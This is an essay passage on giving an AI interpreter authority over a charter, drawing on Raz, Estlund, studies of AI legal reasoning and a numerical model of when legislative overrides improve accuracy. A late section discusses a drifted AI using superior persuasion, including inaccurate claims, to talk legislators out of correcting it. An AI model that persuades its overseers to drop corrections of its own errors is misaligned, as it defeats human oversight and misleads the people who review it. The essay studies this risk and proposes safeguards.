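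The test closest to a charter interpreter's job is small. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both long since replaced, to decide two US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. They posed each question four ways: with no method specified, as a liberal judge, as an originalist with a short description of the method, and as an originalist with a long one. An originalist judge follows the text's original public meaning. The two models gave the same answers to all eight prompts. They followed existing precedent when no method was specified and voted to overrule it under the short originalist prompt. Under the long prompt, which stressed that original meaning is often unclear, they again followed precedent on abortion. The article contradicts itself on how the long prompt affected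 the admissions case.

Coan and Surden then presented counterarguments that any first-year law student could produce, and the models reversed themselves in all eight cases. Coan and Surden call this an illustration, not a robust experiment, and newer models may well be less easily swayed. But a government would hardly need to override an interpreter this easily swayed, because its lawyers could change the ruling by speaking last.

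GPT-4o's consistency in the war crimes appeal seems to conflict with this result. The most likely explanation is that the appeal depended on a precedent, while the constitutional questions depended on which interpretive method to use. If so, models are most consistent on the questions where legislators have the least reason to overrule them.

The choice of model matters too. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Each model was very consistent, and founders who chose one over the other would be choosing a view of what a promise is for, perhaps without noticing.

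These studies compare models with judges, professors and paid survey participants, but not with legislators. The claim that an AI would read a charter better than a parliament is therefore still a guess, though a reasonable one for questions with definite answers.

### Why defer to a better judge?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument for deference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first's directives as binding than by working things out for herself. Legislators under a charter have a reason to comply with it. If they would comply more often by following the AI's rulings than by following their own readings, then on Raz's test the AI has authority over them on what the charter means.

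Raz also explained why halfway deference doesn't work. A legislator who follows the AI only when she agrees with it will do what she would have done without it, and will be right just as often. To benefit from a more capable interpreter, she must sometimes act on rulings she believes are wrong.

On Raz's account, authority can cover some subjects and not others, so the AI might deserve deference on searches and none on elections. Raz later added that his test for legitimate authority applies only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself, and that people must be able to find out whether an authority meets it. That last condition is hard to meet because legislators would need a record of the AI's accuracy that didn't depend on the AI.

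Raz did leave room for correcting clear mistakes, which he distinguished from great ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see the error without redoing the sum, though the total may be only slightly out. An error of several thousand might go unnoticed unless someone checked every line. Legislators would therefore need little ability to follow a rule that lets them overrule only clear mistakes, but the rule may leave the most damaging mistakes uncorrected.

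### What makes the expert the boss?

The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people will dispute any claim about who the experts are.

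One of his arguments applies directly to AI. Suppose we gave educated people extra votes because education improves judgment. They might share a bias that outweighs the improvement and that we can't identify, so a reasonable person could reject the arrangement. The models that Patel and colleagues tested came closest to the views of educated, older white men, so a citizen outside that group has some reason to ask whose judgment the interpreter has learned.

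Founders could answer Estlund that their AI has authority because the charter appointed it, regardless of its expertise. This answer works well for the people who adopted the charter but less well for their grandchildren. Estlund's question is also hard for legislators to answer. Winning an election explains why they may choose policies, but a charter exists partly to limit what election winners may do, so winning doesn't obviously entitle them to decide how far those limits reach.

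Competence also matters to Estlund, who thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democratic procedures tend to do better than chance. A legislature whose overrides were mostly wrong would therefore weaken its claim to authority.

### Is there a right answer to be expert in?

Raz's argument works only if there is a fact about what the charter requires and the AI can know it better than others. Waldron's observation that people disagree about rights in good faith doesn't rule out such a fact, since people also disagree about questions that have answers. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, and he imagined a superhuman judge, Hercules, who could find it. If Dworkin was right, a sufficiently capable AI would come closer to Hercules than anything else people could build.

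Coan and Surden disagree. They place legal questions on a spectrum from deadlines and age limits, where the law leaves little to decide, to disputed constitutional questions, where judges must choose between competing values and no single answer is legally correct. Their example is the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. When asked whether it stops the governor of Colorado from staying in someone's house uninvited, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached opposite conclusions, because only one took the word "soldier" literally. Both gave coherent reasons. Coan and Surden argue that somebody has to choose between the literal words and the principle behind them, and that handing the case to a model only moves that choice to whoever trained it or wrote the prompt.

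A model's answer can also conceal that there was a choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the old puzzle of whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" in a park that bans vehicles. A single confident answer hides the rival readings and presents a judgment about what the rule should cover as a fact about language. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, similarly criticise the idea that a model's output is empirical evidence of what a legal text means. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said that if a case is so close that it could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can ..." (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

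If a charter's founders answered thousands of questions for an AI interpreter, more questions about its meaning would have right answers than is the case for the US Constitution, because there would be a record of what the founders said and a good basis for guessing what else they would have said. The charter would still have gaps where they disagreed or never considered the matter. An honest interpreter would identify these gaps, but there seems to be little reason for it to fill them itself.

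### How accurate must legislators be?

Suppose each ruling is either right or wrong, and an AI makes 1,000 rulings, of which 2 percent are wrong. Legislators are fairly good at spotting mistakes, and override 60 percent of the wrong rulings and only 5 percent of the right ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If an interpreter gets 980 of 1,000 rulings right, legislators who override 60 percent of the wrong rulings and 5 percent of the right ones will correct 12 errors and create 49. The number of errors rises from 20 to 57, and accuracy falls from 98.0 to 94.3 percent. This happens even though the legislators are twelve times as likely to override a wrong ruling as a right one, because there are 49 times as many right rulings as wrong ones.

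If the AI's error rate is *e*, and legislators override a share *h* of its wrong rulings and a share *f* of its right ones, overriding improves accuracy only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With *h* at 60 percent and *f* at 5 percent, overriding helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 7.7 percent of the time. If legislators can't tell right rulings from wrong ones, so that *h* equals *f*, that threshold rises to 50 percent.

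The case for an override is stronger if the AI might have drifted. Suppose there is some chance that it is now wrong in half its rulings, and that otherwise it is still wrong in 2 percent. If it has drifted, the same legislators would fix 300 errors and create 25, a net gain of 275. If it hasn't, they would create 37 more errors than they fix. On average, the override reduces errors if the chance of drift is above about 12 percent (37/312).

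A charter is supposed to last, so even a small yearly chance of drift can add up. If the AI had a 1 percent chance of drifting each year and nobody repaired it, the chance that it had drifted would pass 12 percent in the thirteenth year. Regularly restoring the original version would keep the chance lower, at least for drift that came from learning.

Legislators could also override only what Raz calls clear mistakes. The table adds a cautious legislature that overrides 20 percent of wrong rulings and 0.2 percent of right ones.

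| Legislature | Accuracy if the AI is wrong in 2 percent of rulings | Accuracy if the AI is wrong in 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 98.0 percent | 50.0 percent |
| Overrides 60 percent of wrong rulings and 5 percent of right ones | 94.3 percent | 77.5 percent |
| Overrides 20 percent of wrong rulings and 0.2 percent of right ones | 98.2 percent | 59.9 percent |

The cautious legislature does slightly better than one with no override while the AI is sound, but much worse than the bold one if the AI has drifted. Ideally, legislators would be cautious until they had evidence of drift and bold afterwards, which again requires an independent measure of the AI's accuracy.

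### Questioning the numbers

The calculation treats every override of a right ruling as an error. If the charter leaves some questions open, an override on one of them replaces one acceptable answer with another and doesn't reduce fidelity. The bold legislature would break even with a sound AI if 37 of its 49 supposed errors were of this kind. That could be the case, since legislators tend to fight over open questions and have little reason to override a ruling on, say, the date of a deadline.

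Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Twelve corrections would offset 49 new mistakes if each corrected error would have done about four times as much harm as each new one. One ruling that wrongly let a government postpone elections could easily do more harm than four bad rulings on parking fines.

A governing majority overrides rulings that block its laws, but has no reason to override one that wrongly allows them. The errors that overrides introduce will therefore mostly permit breaches of the charter, which Fallon considers worse than protecting a right too generously, and the AI's mistakes in the government's favor will stand. Patel and colleagues found that models lean towards the government, so mistakes in its favor could be the more common ones. Unlike an override controlled by a majority, an appeal that citizens can bring would catch them.

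The 60 percent may be the most doubtful number, because it requires legislators to recognize most of the mistakes of an interpreter that understands the charter better than they do. They might do so when the mistakes are clear or when they have expert advisers. The 5 percent could also be too low, because a majority that wants a law has a motive to find fault with any ruling against it.

### Could the interpreter persuade its reviewers?

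Legislators will usually hear the AI's reasons before they decide whether to overrule it, and AI is now very good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did no better, and in the last experiment the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as they did.

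Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. So an interpreter that had drifted might defend its wrong rulings about as effectively as a sound interpreter would defend its right ones.

Suppose the AI persuades the bold legislature to drop half its overrides, whether the ruling is right or wrong. If the AI is sound, accuracy rises from 94.3 to about 96 percent. If it has drifted, accuracy falls from 77.5 to about 64 percent, so the override loses much of its value when it is needed.

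These were online participants in conversations that lasted about 14 minutes. Legislators have advisers, party loyalties and weeks to think, and a model can't easily argue a governing party out of its main election promise. Legislators may be easier to sway on an obscure clause that nobody in the party has a view about, which is where drift would be hardest to notice. A model's account of its reasoning may not help them, because, as Posner pointed out in his lecture, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

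The experiments suggest some precautions. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Five to ten months later, the effect of the unrestricted AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A charter could therefore require the AI to give its reasons in a single judgment of limited length, bar it from private conversations with legislators, and make legislators wait some months before voting. But during the wait, the effect of good arguments would fade along with that of bad ones, and a mistaken ruling would stay in force. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the way software presents a model's output affects how much judges rely on it uncritically. Software for legislators could, for example, show the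 AI's answers to several wordings of the same question.

Legislators would also need someone to argue the other side. If the interpreter is an AI that argues better than any human, its opponent would probably have to be another AI. The government could supply one, but it would have a strong incentive to choose a model that favored overriding. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides have equally capable systems, the companies that build them can decide which positions they will argue for. If one company built both the interpreter and the legislators' adviser, the two might make the same mistake, and the legislators would hear no objection to it.
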